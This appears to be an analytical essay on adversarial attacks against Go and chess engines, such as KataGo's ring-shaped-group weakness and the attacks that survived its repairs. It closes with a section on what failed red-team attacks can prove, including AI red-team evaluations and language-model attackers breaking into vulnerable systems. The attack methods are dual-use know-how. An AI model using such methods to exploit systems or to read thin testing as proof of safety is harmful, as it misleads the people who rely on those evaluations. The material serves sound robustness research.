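| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

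More search reduced failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the search eightfold, to 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. If that trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search, depending on the size of the failures.

A genetic algorithm can search for failures deliberately. It keeps the positions on which the engine is most inconsistent, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling, but fewer small ones. In one of three runs it found a difference greater than 1, which random sampling never did.

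Stockfish, the other engine they tested, searches in a different way and can evaluate positions with either a small neural network or expert-written rules. Both versions were consistent on most positions, with differences of 0.25 or less, but both failed every type of check at least occasionally. The two engines scale their evaluations differently, so the results don't show which engine is more consistent.

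Passing all four checks means little by itself, since an engine that rated every position as a draw would do so. KataGo would probably misjudge a ring-shaped group the same way on a rotated board, so the rotation check would miss the weakness behind the cyclic attack. The recommended-move check might catch it, since KataGo's estimate collapses shortly before the capture, but only if the test positions included rings. A failed check shows that the engine is wrong about a position, but not that an opponent could reach that position and win.

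No published trained adversary appears to have beaten a top chess engine, such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, at full strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable and leave attacks on other games to future work. It is unclear whether chess engines are harder to exploit or too few people have seriously tried. Chess also sets a higher bar, because most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. An adversary that only drew its games would not have exploited anything.

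### What Go players had already noticed

People had found several weaknesses in Go engines without any systematic search. Wang and colleagues list some, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, KataGo's developer. Engines misread ladders, a beginner's tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome may depend on a stone on the far side. They sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured. They misplay certain complicated openings. Occasionally they lose to mirror Go, where the opponent copies each move on the opposite side of the board.

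Ring-shaped groups were also a known weakness before the adversary exploited them. After the news of Kellin Pelrine's wins, Wu, who posts as lightvector, answered questions in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek. He recalled that the weakness was first found "in like 2020 or 2021", and that he then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, which all made the same misjudgements. In a post quoted by luigi in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that such groups, like ladders, were known to cause frequent errors, and that the adversary was the first automated attempt to play for them.

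The developer recalled this after the attack, and no post from 2020 or 2021 has turned up to confirm it. But he was in a good position to know, and his two accounts agree.

Wu's posts also explain how a network might count a ring's liberties several times. In simplified terms, it seems to judge a group by counting the liberties and eyes along it in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the count keeps going round, and a ring with 6 liberties might look as safe as a group with 18. Wu says that this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and that in some of the exceptions the group survives anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

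Wu's evidence came from editing positions by hand. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could change one detail and see which groups the network still predicted would live. The large errors appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring. Surrounding other groups did not cause them, and neither did changing whether the surrounded stones were alive. He had also trained smaller networks with fewer layers and observed how far information about an eye spread along a group. He cautioned that none of this is proof.

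Wu's account is compatible with Wang and colleagues' belief that nobody had exploited the weakness before them. Wu and others knew that engines misjudge rings, which are very uncommon in normal play, but not that a player could consistently get an engine to build one, keep it from detecting the danger, and win as a result. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the misjudgement, so their training found it independently.

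Online players quickly learned that a misjudgement by KataGo did not guarantee them a win. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion among Online Go Server users, players studied the adversary's published games and worked out that they had to surround a ring from inside and outside. One of them asked how to make KataGo build the ring. Another captured a large group but still lost because the rest of the board was worth more. Eventually a player beat a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move. A post in RobertJasiek's thread suggests that the winner was a 5-kyu player, an ordinary amateur.

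The adversary therefore deserves more credit for showing that engines misjudge rings badly enough to decide games than for discovering the mistake. Wu's tests showed that the error depends on the ring itself, which no win rate could have established. But people can notice a mistake only if they see the position and know the right answer. In a game that engines play far better than anyone, people will miss many errors for one of these reasons.

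The methods differ most in whether they play out a complete game, because only a win shows that an opponent can reach the weakness.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Is a game actually won? | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | Queries to the victim's strategy | About 130 specialised chips per experiment | Yes | Weaknesses that training never reaches, and games with too much hidden information |
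| Local best response | The bot's strategy for every hand it could hold | Low, with no training | Yes, in chips | Plans that need several steps, and bet sizes left out of the search |
| Adversarial positions | Queries to the engine on any position, and a strong examiner | About 0.7 million network evaluations per game without search, and 38 million at 50 playouts | No | Whether an opponent could reach the position, and errors that the examiner shares |
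| Consistency checks | The engine's evaluations | Hundreds of thousands of positions at 400 nodes each | No | Errors that the engine makes consistently |
| Human discovery | Ordinary use of the engine | Years of play and analysis | For rings, only after the adversary's games showed how | Positions that rarely occur, and errors that people can't recognise |

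## Does repairing a discovered weakness protect the engine?

A repair can stop one attack without removing the underlying weakness. Researchers therefore replay the old adversary against the repaired engine, which is a fixed attack, and also train an adversary against the repaired engine, which is an adaptive attack.

Tseng and colleagues ran both tests on three repairs to KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. KataGo's developers made one repair by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues made the other two by putting another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against adversaries and by building a new engine around a vision transformer. The original cyclic adversary won few games or none against the resulting engines, but new adversaries won more than half of their games against each engine at superhuman settings.

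### Training on ring positions

Some of KataGo's self-play games start from positions its developers picked because the network rarely reaches them on its own. In December 2022, they added positions based on the cyclic adversary's games, but only 0.08% of self-play games started from these. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and adding those raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides of these games with the ring already on the board, so the network learns from the results which rings survive.

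The repair took several hundred million training steps to have much effect, but KataGo eventually stopped losing to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the May 2023 version of KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues continued this training against KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, periodically switching to a newer one. The result, which they called the continuous adversary, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although KataGo had by then received 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as in May.

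The new adversary varied its attack less than the original had, and the group inside the ring nearly always had the same shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had removed some ways of attacking, so the adversary converged on one that still worked.

### The gift attack

The researchers also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early snapshot of the original adversary, from before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the same December 2023 network. This adversary learned what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

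The attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. It has four steps:

1. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, where the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the pair with a single stone.
3. KataGo needs to recapture that stone, but this would restore the board to how it looked before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
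4. The adversary plays there again and completes a second eye, which saves a group that had been dead.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one such game. KataGo, using 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. After move 263 the adversary had one eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would give it a second eye. KataGo made that gift at move 344, and by move 347 the adversary had saved its group. Another gift on the left side, at move 366, decided the game.

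The gift adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, but its win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. The danger is only two or three moves away, so a little extra search finds it. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, along with a marker for every move that the rule forbids. But according to Wu, its predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the rule. His best guess is that the same shape is usually harmless in real games, because the stones are played in a different order, and that the network never learned the rare exception. He also found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions.

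### A second set of positions

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 one. This took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training up to that point. The new adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They named it the big adversary because it builds a larger, more oblong ring.

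The big adversary had trained against victims with no more than 1,024 visits, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped. It also beat older KataGo networks, including the one from December 2023. The weakness it used was therefore probably there before the second repair, and the added positions didn't cover it.

Pelrine tried each attack by hand against the December 2023 network. He succeeded with the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search that part of the board closely enough to find the consequences, which is hard for a person to arrange.

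He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's attack at 512 visits. His win depended on a distraction. The last threat to the ring also threatened to cut off some of KataGo's other stones, so it looked like a natural move even for a player with no interest in the ring. The big adversary's attack was much easier, and he won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. A repair can therefore make one version of the attack very hard for people while leaving another manageable.

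### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had used a small number of positions, mostly made by hand, and they did not want to sacrifice ordinary playing strength. Tseng and colleagues wanted to find out whether a more intensive version of this repair would eventually exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the original 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

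1. They trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped rising. KataGo played 18% of its games against that adversary, which stayed frozen, and the rest against itself.
2. They froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it, as in the original attack.

The 18% figure came from early experiments on how much of the training data should be self-play. When self-play made up 80% or less of the data, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go. When it made up 95% or more, KataGo was slower to learn how to beat the adversary. The researchers chose 90%. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against an adversary, so 82 self-play games in every 100 give

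(82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 18) = 164 / 182 ≈ 90%

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo to defend against them. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits.

But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played very weakly apart from their one trick. In the first round, KataGo stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days didn't eliminate the remaining losses. Every version of KataGo also remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

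Each version of KataGo could beat the adversaries from all previous rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But new adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring. The first one put a small living group inside the ring and got KataGo to form an eye, and the second used a very large inside group. Later adversaries built an inside group that contained one or more kos. The ninth tended to use a small diamond of four stones. A person who knows how to defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one separately.

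The ninth adversary tested the finished engine, because KataGo never trained against it. It won 59% of games against that engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had practised only against victims with up to 512. It also won 36% against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, without ever having played that version before. The same attack worked on both engines even though they had learned from different ring positions.

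The ninth adversary had eight earlier rounds of training to build on, which an outside attacker would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from the early snapshot that they had also used for the gift attack. It was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original adversary had needed against the unrepaired KataGo.

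This adversary is known as the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on its next move. It gets KataGo to build a long ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between the pairs. It is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. Once the ring is almost out of liberties, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, as it would in a normal game, which fills one of the ring's last liberties. The adversary then captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari.

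Training for the other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. The researchers named it the stalling adversary because it passes for its first few moves. When it stalls as Black, KataGo could pass as well and win on komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, says that turning the setting off defeats the adversary, though the researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different adversary.

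Both of these adversaries won most of their games at 512 visits and very few at 4,096. The nine rounds seem to have made KataGo harder to attack when it searches heavily, but not enough to stop the ninth adversary. They also made it about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play at 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### A transformer in place of convolutions

Every engine that had lost to a cyclic attack was known or thought to use a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a large group takes many layers to cross the board. A vision transformer divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and each layer can relate any patch directly to any other. If engines misjudged rings because convolutions process the board locally, a transformer should do better.

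Tseng and colleagues built a 16-layer transformer and trained it by self-play, keeping the rest of KataGo's design. It learned only from games played by transformers, so it could not inherit the weakness by copying KataGo. They estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that it won two of three games against professionals.

The cyclic attack still worked against this engine. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, but the retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine with a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits, and he found this the easiest of his attacks on the repaired engines.

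For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary they had trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the transformer reached a higher playing strength before this happened, which suggests it may be slightly more robust at the same strength.

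Another possibility was that 16 layers were too few for a transformer to follow a ring around a full-sized board. If so, a smaller board should have helped, but the retrained adversary still won on 13×13 boards. The researchers also built an 11×11 position that contained a ring and in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer's average estimate of White's chance of winning was 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

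The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. The type of network may still matter, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

### Win rates with more search

The table shows how the adaptive attacks did against all three repairs. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move. The compute column gives each adversary's total training compute as a share of its victim's. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. For the engine from the nine rounds, the victim's total also includes the training of the adversaries it trained against.

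| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
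| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling | 4,096 | 9% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

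Win rates are comparable only at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues' summary of their results gives higher rates for some of these attacks but omits the victim's visit count, so the table is more useful for comparison.

Extra search helped the engines against every adversary tested at more than one setting, but by very different amounts. Eight times as much search made the atari and stalling adversaries almost harmless. With 16 times as much, KataGo still lost more than half of its games against the big adversary. Extra search also worsened the strongest adversaries' results less than it would have worsened those of a copy of the victim.

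The big adversary's 9% consists mostly of training inherited from its predecessors. The new part, 293 GPU-days, was about 0.7% of its victim's total.

### Why the engines keep misjudging rings

Wu suspects that the network learned a rule that counts a ring's liberties several times. Convolutions would make such a rule easy to learn because they pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer does not rely on passing information between neighbours, yet it makes similar mistakes.

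That weakens the part of the explanation about convolutions, but a faulty counting rule is still plausible. Training on the same sort of games would do as little to push a transformer toward a more accurate rule as it does for a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues don't report testing which rule their transformer learned.

A second explanation is that training included too few rings. The Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening, is a useful parallel. Early versions of KataGo misplayed it until the developers added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, a different kind of network, trained without those positions and lost one of its three games against professionals largely because it misplayed the same opening.

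KataGo's weakness to rings has been harder to fix, and a shortage of training examples can't be the whole reason. After nine rounds of training, 18% of its recent training games were against opponents that built rings, compared with a few tenths of a percent in its official training, but it still lost to a new kind of ring attack.

Wu points out that ring positions vary enormously. The ring may have no eye, a small one or a large one, and its connections may be solid or loose. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may or may not be racing an outside group to see which gets captured first. These four features alone allow

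3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36

combinations, before counting the size and position of the ring, the number of liberties each group has, or any kos. Ordinary capturing races vary as much, but self-play produces them all the time. Wu believes that the network doesn't carry over enough of what it learns from ordinary races to rings, and that its experience of rings covers only a few of the possible kinds. An adversary needs only one kind that still works, and it has little reason to look for more after finding it.

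This fits the results of the nine rounds, where each adversary succeeded with a modest variation on the previous attack. It also means that the differences between the atari, stalling and big attacks may not matter much, since a training run could have settled on any of many variations.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. An engine that plays only against copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that gives up most of the board to capture one group. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium, but they did not test either.

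*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bears on this explanation but wasn't designed to test it. The paper compares two networks of ten blocks each, one purely convolutional and the other, called ResTNet, with three of the convolutional blocks replaced by transformer blocks. Both learned by imitating a million games between strong human players, without self-play.

The test used positions from 24 games in which the original cyclic adversary had made KataGo build a ring. The convolutional network's predictions of who would own the stones at the end were badly wrong, and ResTNet's average squared error was less than half as large. Each network then played on against the adversary 30 times from each position, with the ring already on the board. The adversary won 70% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 24% of its 720 games against ResTNet.

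The convolutional network's errors suggest that a network can misjudge rings even when it is trained without self-play. Large vulnerable rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples seems to matter more than where the games come from. This evidence is limited because both networks were far smaller than KataGo's best. A weak engine could also lose such positions for other reasons.

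ResTNet is a promising design, but its result is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker, because Ju and colleagues tested it only against the fixed original adversary and did not train a new one. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to that adversary, but it lost most of its games to the retrained version.

Normal play, by engines or people, produces few large rings, so networks probably learn a shortcut that fails on them. Adding ring positions would then correct the shortcut for the kinds of ring they cover. The gift attack looks like another case of this, since it also exploits a rule that matters in very few ordinary games.

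### KataGo in 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger convolutional networks that same month, but the researchers did not test these because they would have had to adapt their attack software first.

Since then, KataGo itself has adopted transformers. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental tools for training transformers, but the engine could not yet run the resulting networks. The first transformer networks it could run came out that summer. By late August, KaTrain, a Go practice program built on KataGo, included version 1.18.1 of the engine.

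AI Sensei, a commercial Go-analysis service, announced that it had switched to the strongest transformer network and that its analysis had become significantly stronger, with fewer misreads in complicated fights. The company didn't mention rings. Still, the switch was a notable change from 2024, when Tseng and colleagues' transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation.

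KataGo's transformers may resist cyclic attacks better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer did. If they were trained on KataGo's usual games, their training included ring positions, which the earlier transformer's did not. They would then combine two repairs, the transformer architecture and training on ring positions. Neither repair worked alone, and no published test shows whether they work together.

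In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest engines by playing stupidly (Sanyan Caijing, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”*). He said researchers first beat top engines with a very weak program, and people then learned to do the same. By his account, the human plays chaotic moves, the engine follows along and slowly loses its advantage, and the method works even after giving the engine nine extra stones. He described this as finding a bug rather than winning through strength.

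Ke's description closely matches the cyclic adversary and Pelrine's nine-stone game, both from before KataGo's repairs had taken full effect. The column gives no engine version, search settings or game record, and it calls the engine AlphaGo, which DeepMind retired in 2017. Ke may have been talking about the older results, or he may know of recent unpublished wins. His claim is a good reason to test the new networks but weak evidence that they are vulnerable.

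Nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, whether convolutional or transformer. Retraining an old adversary against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days. A similar run against a current network would directly test whether it can be exploited, but someone would first have to adapt the attack software to the new engine.

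## What does it show when an attack fails?

Suppose someone trains an adversary against KataGo's current networks for a thousand GPU-days, and it loses every test game. It would be tempting to conclude that the repairs have finally worked. But that conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The attacker was strong enough to exploit a weakness that its training came near.
2. The attacker searched widely enough and didn't settle on one idea too early.
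3. The attacker had enough compute and access, so that neither a bigger budget nor the engine's weights would have changed the result.
4. Later attackers will be no better than this one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* questions the third assumption for red-teaming in general, saying that bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. KataGo's weights are public, so a real attacker could have more access than the Go researchers allowed themselves.

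### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

The lopsided rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, who favours rock, loses 0.25 a game to an opponent who always plays paper. An attacker who only tries scissors loses 0.25 a game on average, and playing a million games would just make that estimate more precise. An attacker who also tries rock can break even, but neither attacker will find the weakness without trying paper.

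The same holds in any game. If A is the set of opponents that the attacker tried, then

best score of any opponent in A ≤ best score of any opponent at all

The right-hand side determines exploitability, and an experiment measures only the left. Trying more opponents can raise the left side but never lower it, so an attack produces a lower bound. In Go that bound is twice the win rate minus one, so an attack that wins no games gives

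2 × 0 − 1 = −1

Exploitability is never below 0, so this bound is true of every engine, however weak.

Even a very strong opponent can fail to expose a weakness. Timbers and colleagues point out that the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average with a player who always plays rock. In their tests, near-equilibrium strategies won only 30% as much as a best response in Leduc poker and 87% as much in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. KataGo's results against other top engines are therefore weak evidence about its worst-case performance.

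How far the bound falls short depends partly on how well the attack was built. Two versions of the paper by Timbers and colleagues report the same test, in which their attack played limit hold'em against a player that always calls. The attack collected 69% of the maximum in one version and about 97% in the other. The opponent and the maximum were the same, so the difference came from the attacker. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports a similar problem in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. It used two kinds of attacker on each agent, and some attacks on an agent that imitated human play were weak. The paper attributes this to the attacker's estimates of who was winning, which were wrong for that agent.

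### Zero wins in 50 games

KataGo's May 2023 network had trained on ring positions for five months. Wang and colleagues played their original cyclic adversary against it at 32 visits per move, and the adversary lost all 50 games.

A standard way to put a limit on the true win rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For zero wins in 50 games, the upper end of the 95% interval is the win rate p at which 50 straight losses would have a 2.5% chance:

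(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071

The adversary lost all 50 games at 32 visits, so its true win rate at that setting was probably no higher than about 7%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same adversary won 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%, at 11 visits. If it had kept that win rate at 32 visits, it would still have had about a 5% chance of losing 50 games in a row. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the network won 1,882 of 2,000 games without search, which leaves the adversary with a similar win rate of about 5.9%.

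Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against KataGo networks that had trained on rings. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the same May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, 128 times as much search as in the 50-game test. It also won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

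The 7% limit was correct, but it applied only to the one opponent tested, as it was at the time. A longer test with 5,000 straight losses would have lowered the limit to about 0.07%, but the retrained adversary would still have won just as often.

For this question, it is most useful to count training runs. If ten independent runs with the same recipe all fail, the same calculation puts an upper limit of 31% on the chance that the next one succeeds. Lowering that limit to 7% takes 50 failed runs. At 1,000 GPU-days each, they would use 50,000 GPU-days, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo up to May 2024. No published attack on a Go engine comes close to this scale.

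### Attacks that got stuck

Timbers and colleagues also attacked a chess engine they had trained with AlphaZero's method. Their attack beat an early version, saved after 50,000 batches of data, but failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that further training had made the engine robust.

But the engine was weak. Without search it could not beat Stockfish's lowest level, and with search it beat level 5 but nothing higher, so it was easy to find opponents it couldn't beat. The researchers think the attack failed because the attacking network started from random settings and never won, so it had nothing to learn from. Three separate runs gave similar results, but repeating an attack helps little if every run has the same fault.

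Their attack on Go succeeded, but it exploited how computers score dead stones, much as the pass attack did. A novice network may find a first win of that kind much more easily than a checkmate, so the different results in the two games may be due more to the attacker's early training than to the engines.

The nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo produced the clearest examples. Against the final engine at 4,096 visits, the atari and stalling adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games, while the ninth adversary won 59%. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the first two, they would have had good reason to believe their repair worked against heavy search.

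Some of the earlier rounds were also misleading. The table shows how much training each of the last five adversaries received in its own round and the most search its victim used during that training.

| Round | GPU-days of adversary training | Victim's highest visits in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat when those versions used 16 visits or more. These failures didn't mean the three versions were unbeatable, because the ninth adversary beat every earlier version, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked a little, but they can't rule out that those versions took longer to attack.

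Ordinary engineering mistakes probably contributed. The researchers did not fully correct the mismatch between training and test settings until round 9. In round 4, the adversary won just 3% of its games when the victim's search jumped to 64 visits. The researchers sent it back to practise against an easier version of the engine, which raised the figure to only 5%. Starting the real victim at 4 visits worked better, with no change to the engine itself. They estimate that the extra practice wasted 420 GPU-days.

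A fixed training budget can also end a run too early. Tseng and colleagues had planned to train the seventh adversary for 200 million steps, but its win rate started to climb faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. If the faster climb had begun slightly later, they would have stopped as planned and the run would have been another failure.

The training curve doesn't show whether a failed attack has reached its limit, either. The atari adversary improved fairly steadily and then levelled off. Tseng and colleagues say this fits an attack that can't improve further, but also one about to improve suddenly, as the original cyclic adversary did. They had expected the stalling adversary to be stronger than the atari adversary because it started from a finished attack, but it also failed at high visits. The big adversary started from a finished attack too, with a similarly coarse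 curriculum, and it succeeded. The researchers suggest longer training and luck in the early stages as explanations, but neither reliably predicts which attacks will work against more search.

Later attackers have also done better than earlier ones against the same engine. The continuous adversary won 27% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 65,536 visits, after 1,098 GPU-days of training against that year's networks. The big adversary won 35% at the same setting after 293 GPU-days of training, although it trained against a network released five months later.

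An attack can fail to transfer to another network even when that network has the same weakness. The gift adversary did well against KataGo's networks from around December 2023 but not against older ones, although the older networks misjudge the same positions. The adversary had probably just specialised in steering one particular network into those positions.

### How to make a failed attack more informative

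A failed attack is good evidence only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against a flawed engine. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a formula. The paper is about tests for harmful behaviour in AI models, but the reasoning is general. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the flaw exists, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the flaw doesn't. After n independent failures,

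new odds of a flaw = old odds × ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against flawed systems and 10% of the time against sound ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the system is flawed to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure doesn't change those odds.

For an engine, q₀ is close to zero if success means winning repeatedly through blunders that an amateur would avoid. The hard part is q₁. The final engine from the nine rounds gives a rough idea, because it certainly has a flaw that works at 4,096 visits, and one of the three adversaries trained against it found one. Taking q₁ as a third, an observer who starts at even odds would move as follows:

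After one failed run: 2/3, or a 40% chance of a flaw

After three failed runs: (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30, or 23%

After eight failed runs: (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.04, or 4%

Three runs are far too few to estimate q₁ well, and the successful one built on eight rounds of earlier training. The estimate is also probably too high, because that run is the only reason researchers know this engine is exploitable. Still, one failed run is weak evidence that an engine has no exploitable weakness.

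Software developers can measure q₁ directly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes deliberately inserting flaws into a program to see what share the security testers find. The equivalent for KataGo would be to train several copies to misplay particular shapes, then give attackers who don't know the shapes their usual budget. A check that takes less work is to run the attack on KataGo's 2022 network, which has a well-known weakness. An attack that can't beat that network has no value as a test of the current one. Success on planted flaws is less conclusive, because an artificial flaw may be easier to find than one that has survived years of self-play.

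*Several attackers.* *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with thousands of agents, trained three attackers against each strategy. Two used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the third simply looked one step ahead. The researchers reported the best of the three results as a lower bound. Even against one fixed target, results vary from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) made 400 attempts to break into a computer system with known holes, using several language models as attackers. Depending on the model, between 56% and 85% of the attempts succeeded fully. A single attempt by the weakest model would therefore miss a known hole 44% of the time. Five independent attempts would all miss it less than 2% of the time:

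0.44⁵ ≈ 0.016

The most reliable model was not the most thorough. It never reused stolen passwords, so it could miss routes that require it. The least reliable model took a different path in 98 of its 100 runs. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes a similar point about human teams. Repeating the exercise may not widen its coverage if the team is put together the same way each time.

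The choices that matter for a trained adversary are its starting point, curriculum and reward, which work somewhat like the instructions given to human testers. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of risk named in those instructions changes what testers find about as much as the choice of AI model under test does. An exercise can't rule out problems that nobody asked the testers to look for. The Go experiments fit this pattern only partly, because the gift and atari adversaries started from the same snapshot but learned quite different attacks.

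A final win rate doesn't show whether the adversary was still improving. Plotting win rate against training compute, at several levels of the victim's search, shows this and lets others compare how much compute it takes to attack different engines. A flat curve is better evidence of robustness than one that was still rising when training stopped, but it isn't conclusive, because the original cyclic adversary stalled for a long time before it improved.

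*Estimates of what remains.* Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Testers can do the same with flaws. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method, which relies on two independent samples. If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is

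12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. The estimate is unreliable for small samples. It is also too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, because that inflates the overlap. Most published Go adversaries descend from the same original adversary, so their overlap is a poor guide to how many other attacks exist. If both teams find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

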